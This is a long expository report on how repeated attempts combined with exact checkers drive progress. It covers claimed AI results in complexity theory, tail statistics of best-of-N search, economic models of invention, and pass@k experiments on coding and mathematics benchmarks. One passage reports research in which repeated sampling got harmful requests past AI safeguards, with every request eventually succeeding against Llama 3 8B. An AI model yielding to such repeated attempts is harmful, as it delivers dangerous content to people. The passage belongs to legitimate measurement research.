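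Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed k, the algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m conditions has a solution in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The first factor is only a fixed power of the formula's size. In the second, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

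Cook quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of the result, in which n is the number of variables in the formula. For every ε > 0, there is an algorithm that takes at most a constant times a power of the formula's size times 2^(εn) steps. With ε = 0.01, adding a hundred variables doubles the last factor, while it multiplies the time for exhaustive search by about 10^30. But the constant depends on ε and may be enormous.

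Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. OpenAI's covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this still refutes ETH. Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended result, so a person has to read it. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read OpenAI's and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the result for the slower time.

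### Shortcuts in theory and in practice

The formula suggests that the advantage over exhaustive search appears slowly. The table shows the exponent as a multiple of n, with logarithms to base 2 and the constant hidden by the O assumed to be 1. Exhaustive search has an exponent of n, so only values below 1 are an improvement.

| Number of variables | Exponent in OpenAI's paper | Exponent in OpenAI's Lean proof |
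|---|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The number 2^256 is about 10^77, roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A formula would need far more variables than that before the algorithm stopped testing every setting. Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the version in the main text tests every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the announced running time, does so for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula), a number with 39,457 digits. OpenAI's algorithm therefore tests every setting for any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

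Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". The programs people use for SAT in practice are often fast but come with no such guarantee. Most rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Suppose the program tries including Ann. Then Carol must come, so Bob must come too, but Bob and Carol can't both come. The program therefore rules Ann out, which eliminates four of the eight guest lists at once, and adds this to the conditions so that it never tries her again. In large formulas, a single conflict can rule out an enormous number of settings.

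Fortnow wrote in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that such tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicted that the algorithm that refuted ETH "will never beat" CDCL. He may be right about that algorithm, but impractical methods sometimes have practical successors. The first polynomial-time method for linear programming, from 1979, was too slow to be useful, but a practical one followed in 1984. A month after the first refutation of ETH, Cook noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler one had appeared, though it is not necessarily faster.

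A shortcut can also be too slight to matter in practice. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Testing every triple takes about n³ steps, and a well-known method takes about n². A new method that lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would make little practical difference.

Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the time on a billion numbers. It would halve the time only once the list reached about 10^376 numbers. It would still matter in theory, because researchers have inferred the difficulty of many other problems from the assumption that the exponent for 3SUM can't fall below 2.

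### Hardness confirmed, and P versus NP

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each condition links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the conditions can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by choosing a value for one variable, following the links, and trying another value if they clash. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the puzzles become hard when some conditions have to fail. For instance, if each variable has enough possible values, it should be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT, to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the conditions can hold together from those in which at most 1% can.

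OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean version. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls expecting in January that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. The proof implies that for many problems, even an approximation slightly better than the standard one is NP-hard, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. For example, a host may want to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard.

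Many experts had expected computers to be able to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in close to n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports another OpenAI result, a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which rules out that shortcut. The proof doesn't assume that any other problem is hard.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. If P equals NP, the approximations that Unique Games makes NP-hard can also be computed in polynomial time. Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH. It rose to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. A day or so later he wrote that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Before the algebraic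 proofs, on 4 November, Fortnow had written that a proof of P ≠ NP would need techniques that AI wouldn't come up with on its own.

Proofs of hardness can be as far from practice as galactic algorithms. VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of an n × n table but without the minus signs. Anthropic's proof shows that the number must grow at least like n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the power is about 2.4 for a table with a million rows and reaches 10 when n is about 10^434. The best known method takes about 2^n operations. So the theorem doesn't rule out a method that is fast at every size anyone will use, and a proof of P ≠ NP might not rule one out for SAT either.

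### Which ciphers are affected

The refutation of ETH doesn't break any cipher, since an algorithm can be subexponential and still far too slow to use. Four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November concern cryptography directly. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes one of them, which gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers called the attack galactic. Even at the standards' lowest security level, it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, whereas trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128. The panel found no new attack by ordinary computers, and the other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption.

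The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December may be more serious, though the companies didn't say which systems are affected. They added in their joint statement that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that one weakness affects "a weaker version" of elliptic curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. Elliptic curves protect web browsing, messages and cryptocurrency wallets. For a well-chosen curve with 256-bit keys, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, and a shortcut could greatly reduce that number.

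As of 8 December, nobody had publicly said which curves are affected or how much work the attack takes. The reported version of elliptic curve cryptography is the only named system that may be affected in practice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain unbroken, and Martin says the rumours that AI had broken RSA are false.

### Searching for the method

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to spend trials on finding a method instead of a solution. His universal search runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the computing time. Whenever a program produces a candidate solution, the checker tests it, and the search stops at the first one that passes. If some program of L bits can solve the problem in t steps, the universal search solves it in roughly

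2^L × t

steps, plus the time for checking, even though nobody knows in advance which program will succeed.

If the right program takes one second to run and is 20 bits long, the search takes about 12 days. At 30 bits it takes 34 years, and at 100 characters, or 800 bits, it takes about 7 × 10^240 seconds. As with the search for a key, a thousand times more machines can search only ten more bits in the same time.

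The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the problem, so on SAT formulas that have a solution, Levin's search is as fast as the best possible algorithm, apart from a constant factor too large for practical use. Since a subexponential algorithm for SAT exists, Levin's 1973 algorithm must also be subexponential on those formulas, though nobody could prove this before October 2026.

A language model also searches for methods, but it doesn't treat all programs of the same length as equally likely. In 14 million tokens, a model can't write out more than 14 million separate ideas. That many blind trials would cover every program of up to 22 bits, which is less than three characters of text. The model found an algorithm that takes a whole paper to explain, so what it learned in training must have raised the chance of success per trial by an astronomical factor. (The 14 million tokens don't include the cost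 of training.)

People can now search for methods this way because they have a good checker. A proof can show that an algorithm is fast on every input, which running it on examples can't do, and Lean can check the proof. A commenter on one of Aaronson's posts pointed to a site where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP.

A method is also more useful than a single solution, because whoever has the method can use it on every problem of the same kind. Finding one key by exhaustive search doesn't help find the next, but a weakness in the cipher may expose all of them. Users can counter an attacker's extra machines by making their keys slightly longer, but they may have to replace the cipher if the attacker finds a good method.

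Searching for a shortcut to the idealised lock is pointless, because it has been proven that there is none. For other problems believed to have no shortcut, one can be found at any time, and some people may know of it before others. According to the Times's sources, Anthropic knew about the weakness in elliptic curves by October, so for a while one company may have known of a shortcut while everyone else believed there was none.

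A group that keeps a method to itself could have a decisive advantage, even over rivals with more machines. But the known leads of 2026 were short. OpenAI reportedly reproduced the elliptic curve result in November, and the two companies found their algorithms for 3-SAT on the same day. Rumours may be part of the reason. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a result of their own after hearing of a possible AI proof. These short leads between two rich companies are weak evidence about poorer rivals, and any method that somebody has managed to keep secret would be missing from this record.

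## How the best result grows with the number of trials

Battery designs vary in quality, whereas a guessed encryption key either works or fails. Someone who tests a thousand designs can therefore keep the best one even if none is ideal. How much the best result improves with more trials depends on the upper tail of the quality distribution, meaning how quickly candidates become rarer as the standard rises.

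### Three kinds of tail

Suppose a proposer generates N independent candidates and an exact checker scores them. The best will probably land near the score z that one candidate in N exceeds on average, where

N × P(score > z) = 1.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a precise version of this for any continuous distribution. If a single candidate exceeds a score with probability m/N, all N candidates fall short of it with probability (1 − m/N)^N, which approaches e^(−m) as N grows. The best candidate therefore falls short of the one-in-N score about 37% of the time, but falls short of the five-in-N score only 0.7% of the time.

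Solving the equation for z gives a different rate of growth for each kind of tail.

- On a bell curve, such as people's heights, P falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), where z counts standard deviations above the mean. The best of N is about √(2 ln N).
- On an exponential distribution, P = e^(−z), where z is in multiples of the average. The best is about ln N.
- On a power law, which the sizes of large cities follow, P = z^(−β) for some constant β. The best grows like N^(1/β).

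| Trials | Bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the average) | Power law with β = 2 (multiples of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 890 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 21.3 | 28,000 |

The table gives expected values, which differ a little from the rough formulas. For a thousand draws from a bell curve, √(2 ln N) gives 3.7, but the true value is 3.2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls the formula "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples and gives 6.45 for the best of ten billion draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides a closer fit for N up to a hundred million, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4.

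In all three columns, the chance that the next candidate beats the best so far is about 1/N after N trials. Jones compares this to weather records. In a stable climate, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K. Doubling the number of trials therefore gives an even chance of a new record whatever the distribution, and the tail determines only how much better the new record is.

### What a thousandfold lead gains

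Suppose simulated battery designs last 1,000 charging cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A large group that tests a million designs can expect its best to last about 1,486 cycles, while a rival that tests a thousand can expect its best to last about 1,324. If their proposers are equally good, the large group will have the better battery 1,000 times out of 1,001, but by only about 162 cycles on average.

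The rival can make up the difference without any extra trials by raising its average design from 1,000 cycles to 1,162. Even a 2% rise in the average, to 1,020 cycles, would improve the rival's best result as much as doubling its trials. The large group would need almost three times as many trials to gain the same 20 cycles. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion trials, would improve the large group's best result by only about 123 cycles.

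More varied designs would also help the rival. If it raised its standard deviation from 100 to 150 and kept the same average, its best of a thousand would match the large group's best of a million. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a similar contest between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, and finds that averages matter most when there are few candidates and spreads when there are many. For example, one proposer's designs might average 1,100 cycles with a standard deviation of 50, and another's 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The first proposer is ahead until each has made about 27 attempts. After a million attempts each, the second leads by 143 cycles.

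A small lead in quality can still decide a contest if results must meet a threshold. If a car maker will accept only batteries that last at least 1,440 cycles, about five designs in a million qualify. The large group then has a probability of over 99% of finding one, and the rival about 0.5%. The arithmetic is the same as in the pass-or-fail case, so forecasting who wins requires specifying whether being slightly worse counts as losing.

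On a power law with β = 2, the large group's best result is about 32 times as good as the rival's, because it runs 1,000 times as many trials and 1,000^(1/2) is about 32. To catch up without more trials, the rival would have to make every candidate 32 times better. Making every candidate 10% better would help only as much as running 21% more trials. A 32-fold lead can be decisive even without a threshold. The size of the lead depends heavily on the exponent, though, and running 1,000 times as many trials only doubles the best result when β = 10.

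Some qualities also have a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of a thousand averages 99.9, and more trials can raise that average by at most 0.1. People often don't know which kind of tail a distribution has. A thousand trials contain only about ten candidates from the top 1%, which is too few to tell a power law from a somewhat thinner tail.

### Invention as search

Economists have used this mathematics to explain growth. In Kortum's model (*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, 1997), researchers draw production techniques at random from a distribution, and industry uses the best found so far. A draw that beats the best is a breakthrough and leads to a patent. After K draws, the next one is a breakthrough with probability about 1/K, so breakthroughs become harder to find. If the number of draws per year grows in proportion to K, the flow of patents stays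 constant. Kortum used this to explain why patenting had stayed roughly level for forty years while research employment rose sharply.

Steady economic growth then requires a power-law tail. If the number of trials K grows by 4% a year and the tail exponent β is 2, the best technique improves by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the best technique improves in proportion to ln K, so the same 4% growth in trials adds a fixed amount each year, and the percentage improvement shrinks over time.

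Jones doubted that the power law was necessary, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. The logarithm of 2^N is about 0.69N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to N on an exponential tail and to √N on a bell curve. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year in the exponential case and 1% in the bell-curve case. Combinations multiply fast enough to offset these thin tails. (Some tails are so thin that even combinations produce only linear growth.)

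Patent data somewhat favour Jones's model over Kortum's, but they aren't conclusive. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents because each breakthrough is a large proportional improvement, while Jones's predicts an exponentially rising flow because each one is small. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model the rise in US patents would imply eight times faster economic growth, which hasn't happened. He acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. A text-based measure of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over a century, but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

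A harder problem for his model is that somebody has to evaluate the recipes. A hundred ingredients make 1.3 × 10^30 possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to process potential ideas into usable form, more than our ability to generate them.

Jones replies that people can quickly dismiss bad combinations, such as the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters find good moves among enormous numbers of lines of play. This is true of people, but it doesn't fit the model very well. Dismissing a recipe without testing it is a shortcut that works because similar recipes tend to have similar quality. The model assumes that every recipe's quality is an independent draw, so knowing about other chicken dishes wouldn't help anyone predict the quality of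 chicken ice cream. Jones leaves the case of related recipes to future research.

A machine that has to test every recipe gains much less from combinations. With 10^18 tests it can cover every recipe from 59 ingredients, and a thousand times more tests would add only ten ingredients, because each one doubles the number of recipes. If computing power grows exponentially, so does the number of tests, as in Kortum's model, rather than combinatorially, as in Jones's. The best result then improves by the same amount each year if recipe quality has an exponential tail, and by less each year if it follows a bell curve.

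*Finding Needles in Haystacks* therefore models AI's contribution to research as better predictions of which combinations have the highest potential, or in this report's terms, a better proposer rather than more trials. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, models research productivity as the product of four factors, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing them. He warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process, but his formula understates this. Because the factors are multiplied, making idea generation ten times better raises output tenfold however slow testing is. A laboratory that can test only a hundred designs a year, however, gains nothing from a longer list of designs unless the designs are also better.

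### Why coverage follows a power law

Power laws also appear when candidates either pass or fail, if there are many problems of varying difficulty. On a single problem where each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Coverage, also called pass@k, averages over many problems, and the average failure rate can fall much more slowly.

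Suppose the success rates of a large set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

Suppose attempts are independent and the chance of success per attempt varies across problems, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that every attempt fails is then 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with a 50% chance of success per attempt, it is only 0.2% after nine. The average falls more slowly because the problems that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones.

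The same reasoning works for other mixtures. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems with a success rate p well above 1/k and few with p far below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is c × p^(b−1), where c and b are positive constants, that share is (c/b) × k^(−b). The full integral changes only the constant in front, so the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. A small b means many problems have tiny success rates.

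Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a power law in the density near zero. They examined attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to get several AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

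The average failure rate across all requests followed a power law for most systems, but not for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Every harmful request got past its safeguards within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of extremely hard cases slowed the fall in the average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes mathematically how failure falls faster than any power law when problems with tiny success rates are rare enough. For example, if no problem has a success rate below 1%, a thousand attempts leave at most about 0.004% unsolved.

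*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted coverage curves for several language models and found exponents of about 0.35. At that exponent, halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 720 times as many. The fit also includes a ceiling on coverage to account for problems the model may never solve.

Levi showed that the curves can be fitted about as well by assuming that later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones, so that k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. In one version of the formula, a thousand attempts count as only 7.5. But when researchers sample a fixed model repeatedly with the same prompt, the attempts are independent by design, so differences between problems are the more natural explanation. Levi presents the repetition assumption only as an effective description.

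Extrapolating these curves is risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some AI systems have billions of interactions a day, so companies and regulators want to predict rare events from small samples. At a billion interactions a day, an event with a one-in-a-million chance happens about a thousand times a day.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of success rates, using the share of problems with no successes to estimate the hard end. On simulated data, this matched the accuracy of the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computing, but the method depends on assuming the right kind of curve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if p is a problem's success rate, n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Coverage at k attempts depends on the averages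 up to p^k, so two sets of problems, however large, can look identical after ten attempts per problem but differ in coverage after a thousand.

### Spending attempts across many problems

*More Bang for the Buck* applies this to someone with a limited number of attempts and a long list of problems. One approach, which the paper calls solve-to-completion, is to work on each problem until it is solved and then start the next. If b is below 1, there are so many hard problems that 1/p, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a problem, has an infinite average. The number of problems solved after t attempts therefore grows only like t^b.

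For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, the exponent was 0.34, so in the long run a thousand times as many attempts would solve only about ten times as many problems of that kind. For DeepSeek's model on the software issues in SWE-bench Lite, the exponent was 0.12, so the same increase in attempts would solve only 2.3 times as many.

The proposed remedy, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at every problem, removes those it solves, and repeats with the rest. It works because failure is evidence of difficulty. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt at a problem succeeds half the time, but after eight failures on the same problem, the next attempt succeeds only one time in ten. The paper proves that when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, no other way of dividing up independent attempts solves more problems on average.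 With an unlimited supply of new problems, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The proof also covers checkers that make mistakes, provided that their false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than one.

To test the method, the researchers replayed recorded attempts at 266 of the SWE-bench Lite issues.

| Share of issues solved | Attempts, solve-to-completion | Attempts, Reset-and-Discard |
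|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 |

Reset-and-Discard needed 35 times fewer attempts than solve-to-completion to solve 5% of the issues, and about 17 times fewer to solve 25%. But solve-to-completion is a weak baseline, since few people would make thousands of attempts at one software issue before trying the next.

Reset-and-Discard also has diminishing returns on a finite list of issues. Raising coverage from 5% to 25% took almost ten times as many attempts, because the easy issues ran out. After n full rounds, every issue has had up to n attempts, so coverage is exactly pass@n and follows the same power law as before. The researchers suggest sending the remaining issues to a larger model, which may have a higher chance of success on each attempt. Someone who needs to solve one particular hard problem gains nothing from the method, because they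 have no easier problem to move on to.

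## Experiments with repeated attempts and an exact checker

To measure what repeated attempts achieve, researchers give a language model the same problem many times and let a proof checker, a known answer or a strong set of software tests judge each attempt. They want to estimate coverage, or pass@k. A single batch of k attempts gives a noisy answer, so they usually make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones. If c of the n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

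1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and gets two right. There are 120 possible batches of three attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^3 would be simpler, but it gives 49%, and on average that method underestimates.

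The formula works only for k up to n. At k = n it gives 1 for any problem with at least one correct attempt and 0 for the rest, so the right-hand end of a published curve can depend on a few lucky attempts. Zero correct attempts also doesn't show that the model can't solve a problem. If the true success rate is 3/n, all n attempts fail about 5% of the time.

### From a thousand attempts to a million

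Programming contests suit these experiments because hidden tests decide whether a program works. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each problem but, as in a real contest, could submit only a few. It first ran every program on the examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved and submitted at most ten, starting with the largest groups.

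AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0% of the problems after writing a thousand programs for each, 26.2% after ten thousand, 31.8% after 100,000 and 34.2% after a million. Writing a thousand times as many programs raised the share by about 13 percentage points. The limit of ten submissions per problem explains some of the slowdown, since the share levelled off less when Li and colleagues counted every program as a submission. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed even the example tests.

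Two years later, Brown and colleagues ran simpler experiments on ordinary language models. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem in grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, Lean proofs and programming contests, and 250 attempts per software issue in SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek's model solved 56% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43% using two stronger models.

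Some of the weakest models gained the most. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth of that size, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. The mathematics result is less convincing because the checker compared only final answers, and a weak model can probably guess many of those by luck in 10,000 attempts. On the programming contests, where luck hardly helps, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

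Software tests aren't perfectly exact either. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass code on one run and fail the same code on another, though leaving these issues out barely changed the results. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Current models

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 of these problems.

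| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Cut in unsolved problems from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | |
| 2 | 101 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 114 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 123 | 5.1% |
| 16 | 130 | 4.2% |
| 32 | 134 | 2.5% |

GPT-5's coverage levelled off sooner than the power law described in the previous section predicts. Under that law, every doubling of the number of attempts would solve the same proportion of the remaining problems, but here that proportion fell by two thirds. Epoch AI also picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, and it solved none. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however many times it ran, and that all the models of the time together would stay below 70%.

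Better models soon passed that level. They had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier gain on the hardest 48 problems. Previous models had solved 13 of them across all their runs combined. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before.

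Repeated attempts still help current models when only a few problems remain unsolved. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives a model tools for writing Lean proofs and keeps it working until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out. GPT-5.5 proved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench with one run per problem, and the last two after extra attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition in one run each and needed up to six attempts for the twelfth.

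But Moalla and colleagues also found that one long attempt can be cheaper than several short ones. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, counting failures. Matching that success rate with three shorter attempts cost $202. Repeated attempts did reach higher success rates at larger budgets.

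Results were more mixed on much harder, open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes tests on 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, with Lean as the checker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with one attempt and a $300 limit per problem. The four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it solved three more.

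Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, another in all four, and a third in two of four. It found one proof in three attempts for each of the other two. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed. If each of those attempts had even a 5% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would be about one in 7,000. So Astra mostly either solved a problem fairly often or had very little chance of solving it. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

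### What a better proposer is worth

A small model needs less computation per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same total computation. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 70 billion. When both used the same amount of computation, the small model had higher coverage on arithmetic, competition mathematics and Lean proofs, but the large model was almost always the better choice on programming contests.

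They made a similar comparison in dollars on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The prices and models are from 2024, but the results show that five cheap attempts can beat one expensive attempt when the cheap model is only slightly worse.

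More attempts are a poor substitute for knowledge when the gap in knowledge is large. Li and colleagues trained one version of AlphaCode only on contest problems and another first on a large collection of public code and then on contest problems. The version trained only on contest problems solved 10.5% of the problems with 100,000 programs each. The version trained first on public code solved 12.4% with 1,000 programs each, a hundredth as many.

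The differences are even larger on PutnamBench. The first five rows below come from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), and the last comes from Moalla and colleagues.

| System | Attempts per problem | Problems solved, of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM 7B | 4,096 | 4 |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 3,200 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 | 86 |
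| Hilbert | 1,840 on average | 462 |
| GPT-5.5 with h1 | 1 | 670 |

The attempts in this table involve different amounts of work. A single attempt with h1 can include hundreds of rounds of correction, and the longest successful one in any of Moalla and colleagues' tests took 95 hours. InternLM's 4,096 attempts were far shorter. Still, the number of attempts can't explain such large differences in results, since Goedel-Prover-V2 solved over 20 times as many problems as InternLM with far fewer attempts.

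A smaller model can be a better proposer. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters proved 89.8% of the statements in a standard test with 2,048 attempts per statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 88.9% with 8,192. The smaller model came later and had better training data, so here progress in training made up for both its smaller size and fewer attempts.

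Researchers can measure this trade more precisely in board games, because they can vary training and search separately. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a search program explores the continuations that the network rates as promising.

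On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. This held until the search examined only one position. Training happens once, but search is repeated at every move. Someone solving a single problem may therefore prefer more search, while a company whose model will answer millions of questions has a strong reason to spend more on training.

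Andy Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew a number of random values proportional to its compute and the highest value won. With ten times the compute, this lottery gives a win rate of 91%, and Jones's fitted curve gives about 95%. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a thousandfold increase would allow perfect play on boards only three or four sizes larger.

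These trade-offs may not hold for problems with an exact checker, because a game search builds on what it has already explored and the network's estimate of a position can be wrong. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also games with simple rules.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a proposer with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 821 competition problems that weren't in its training set.

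| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the share of problems that the model solved with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved about five percentage points fewer than the base model. Yue and colleagues found that base models also caught up with more attempts across several model sizes and in programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so training seemed to have made the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

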